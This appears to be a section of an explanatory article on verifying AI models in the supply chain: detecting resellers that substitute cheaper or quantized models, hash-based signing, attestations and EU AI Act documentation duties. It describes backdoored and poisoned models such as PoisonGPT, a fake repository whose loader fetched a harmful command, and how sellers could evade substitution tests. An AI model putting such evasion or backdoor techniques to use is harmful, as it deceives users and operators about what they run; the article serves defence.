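Resellers can also change a model's behaviour by adding instructions. For one short question, the official service counted 36 input tokens, but three resellers reported about 4,400. Wu and colleagues note that either a long hidden system prompt or false accounting would explain the difference. In an early trial, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 when the researchers removed one of their own instructions about when to refuse. A low score at a reseller may therefore come from the right model with unhelpful instructions.

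### How easily a seller can avoid detection

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that costs less than five US cents. The tester repeatedly asks the reseller's model and the official one to pick a letter, number or colour. Models favour some options even when the choice should be random, so the tester can compare how often the two models pick each option. The test uses five questions and 250 requests in total.

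For each question j, the tester calculates a p-value pⱼ, the probability of seeing at least as large a difference if both services behaved identically. A method called the Cauchy combination test merges the five results. With equal weights, it calculates

T = average of tan((½ − pⱼ)π)

and converts T into an overall p-value,

p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

Suppose one question gives a p-value of 0.001 and the other four give 0.5. The first contributes about 318 and the others nothing, so T is about 64 and the overall p-value is about 0.005. One question with a clear difference is therefore enough to raise suspicion, even if the models give similar answers to the rest. But Miao and colleagues found that changing the settings can trigger the test even when the model is the right one.

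Closely related substitutes are harder to detect. Wu and colleagues simulated sellers that answer some requests for GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model. Their test flagged only 4% of the sellers that used Luna for a quarter of requests, and 77.7% of those that used it for half.

Compressed copies may be even harder to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell the output of four open-weight models from that of their quantized versions, but these did no better than guessing. Asking a model its name doesn't help, because a quantized copy gives the same name as the original. Cai and colleagues also point out that a seller who recognises a well-known test question can send it to the genuine model and answer other questions with the cheaper one.

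### How signing works

A signature protects files, so it can help people who download a model more directly than people who buy access to one. It relies on a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to create a second file with the same hash.

Suppose OpenAI wanted to sign Privacy Filter. It would calculate the hash of every file, put the hashes in a list called a manifest, and sign the manifest with a private key that only OpenAI holds. A user who downloads the model recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature with OpenAI's matching public key. If any listed file has changed, its hash won't match the one in the manifest, and if an attacker changes the manifest as well, the signature check will fail.

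The user also has to know that the public key belongs to OpenAI. The attackers behind Open-OSS could have created their own key and signed every file in their repository, and a program that checked only whether the signatures were valid would have accepted them. To detect the fake, the program would have to require a signature from OpenAI, and the user would have to run this check before running the loader.

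The signature also has to cover everything in the repository. If OpenAI had signed only its weights, the attackers could have put the genuine weights and their valid signature beside the malicious loader. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this gap by changing unsigned templates and metadata. According to the paper, signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs would stop the attack, but few open repositories do so. A strict program would also reject files that the manifest doesn't list, such as the fake repository's loader.

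The loader fetched its harmful command from the web, so the attackers could replace that command without changing any file in the repository. If a trusted publisher signed a loader that worked this way, users could verify every file and still run a command the publisher had never seen. The safest policy is to refuse models that need to run their own code.

If EleutherAI had signed its models, users could have detected PoisonGPT by checking the signature, because Mithril Security could not have signed as EleutherAI. But the signature would still have been valid if someone at EleutherAI had edited the model before the group signed it.

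In the insurer's case, the model came from the publisher named on the page, but that publisher wrote a false model card. A signature on the card would prove who wrote it but wouldn't correct the false statement about the base model. IplanRio could also have validly signed Rio's original card, which left out Nex-N2-Pro.

Signing a false card creates evidence against the publisher. If the insurer later sued, the publisher could hardly deny naming the wrong base model or claim that somebody else had edited the page. This might discourage companies with a reputation to protect, but an anonymous uploader can abandon one key and create another.

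### Compressed copies

Many people run a copy of a model that a third party has quantized. The developer's signature on the original weights doesn't cover this copy, because quantization changes the files and therefore their hashes. The third party can sign the copy, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that someone who had inserted a backdoor could sign it just as easily.

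A user could check the copy by quantizing the original weights again and comparing the hashes. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories on Hugging Face that use GGUF, a common format for quantized models. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the quantization under the study's rules, partly because the format has no place to record the computer and software settings used. For 148 of them, the source weights and any calibration data (statistics that guide the rounding) appeared to be obtainable.

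The settings matter because computers can round the same calculation differently. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 1.11 − 1.36. If it rounds after multiplying, it gets 1.37 − 1.36 = 0.01. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0053. Differences like this can change how the program compresses a group of weights, so two honest people can start with the same model and produce files with different hashes. The rounding differences had a negligible effect on quality in the one model that Liu and Tsai tested.

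They also tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories. The model cards gave enough information to reproduce only one. When they added the missing rounding setting and the precision used for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly on one type of computer. Publishers could therefore make many copies checkable by recording a few more details. A match would show that the source weights were compressed faithfully, but any backdoor in those weights would still be in the copy.

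### Attestations and bills of materials

An attestation applies the same idea to the process of making a model. For the insurer's model, it might state that the file with hash 7c4e… came from a base model with hash a91b…, training data with hash d220… and a particular version of the training code. Because the statement includes the model's own hash, attaching it to a different file would create a detectable mismatch. If the base model has its own attestation, the engineers can trace the model's origins back another step.

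A bill of materials is a list of a product's components. Tan and colleagues, who also proposed quarantining poorly documented models, would use one to record a model's file format, security scans and any code that comes with it. A company's software would check this list and the attestation automatically before admitting the model. If the publisher of the fake Privacy Filter had declared that it contained no code, the software could have spotted the loader and blocked it. With an honest declaration, the company would have known there was a program to inspect.

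How much an attestation proves depends on who signs it:

- If the insurer's publisher signs its own attestation, the engineers still have only the publisher's word, because it can enter the hash of a famous base model that it never used.
- If an outside company runs the training and signs the record, the publisher cannot lie alone, but the engineers have to trust that company.
- If the training runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs, the engineers have to trust the chip's maker and somebody has to check what the program does.

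The hash of a training dataset does not show who wrote the data. A developer could truthfully attest that it had trained a model on a particular file of answers without mentioning that Claude had written them all. Detecting undisclosed distillation would require another attestation of how the dataset was made. An accurate record of what went into a model also cannot show that the model is safe.

Trusted hardware could also help people who buy access to a model, because it could sign a statement of which weights the seller's computer was running. Cai and colleagues consider this a promising way to prevent substitution, but it requires the seller's cooperation. If the request passes through a reseller, the signed statement would also have to cover any instructions the reseller added and any changes it made to the answer.

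Adoption of model signing is still limited, though projects such as Sigstore, which provides free signing tools, and Nvidia's model catalogue support signed models. Tan and colleagues write that developers rarely use cryptography to tie claims about training to the model files.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they designed and trained each model. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation, and companies that build the model into their own products are entitled to a less detailed version. The documentation form in the EU's voluntary code of practice has a field for the name of any general-purpose model that the developer modified to make the new one. The public sees only a summary of the training content, but the European Commission's template for that summary also has an entry for the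 original model.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights must still publish the summary, but they are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on these duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. By its own estimate of the computing involved, Cursor would have passed that threshold with Composer 2. The publisher of the insurer's model almost certainly would not have, because an ordinary fine-tune uses a tiny fraction of the original computing.
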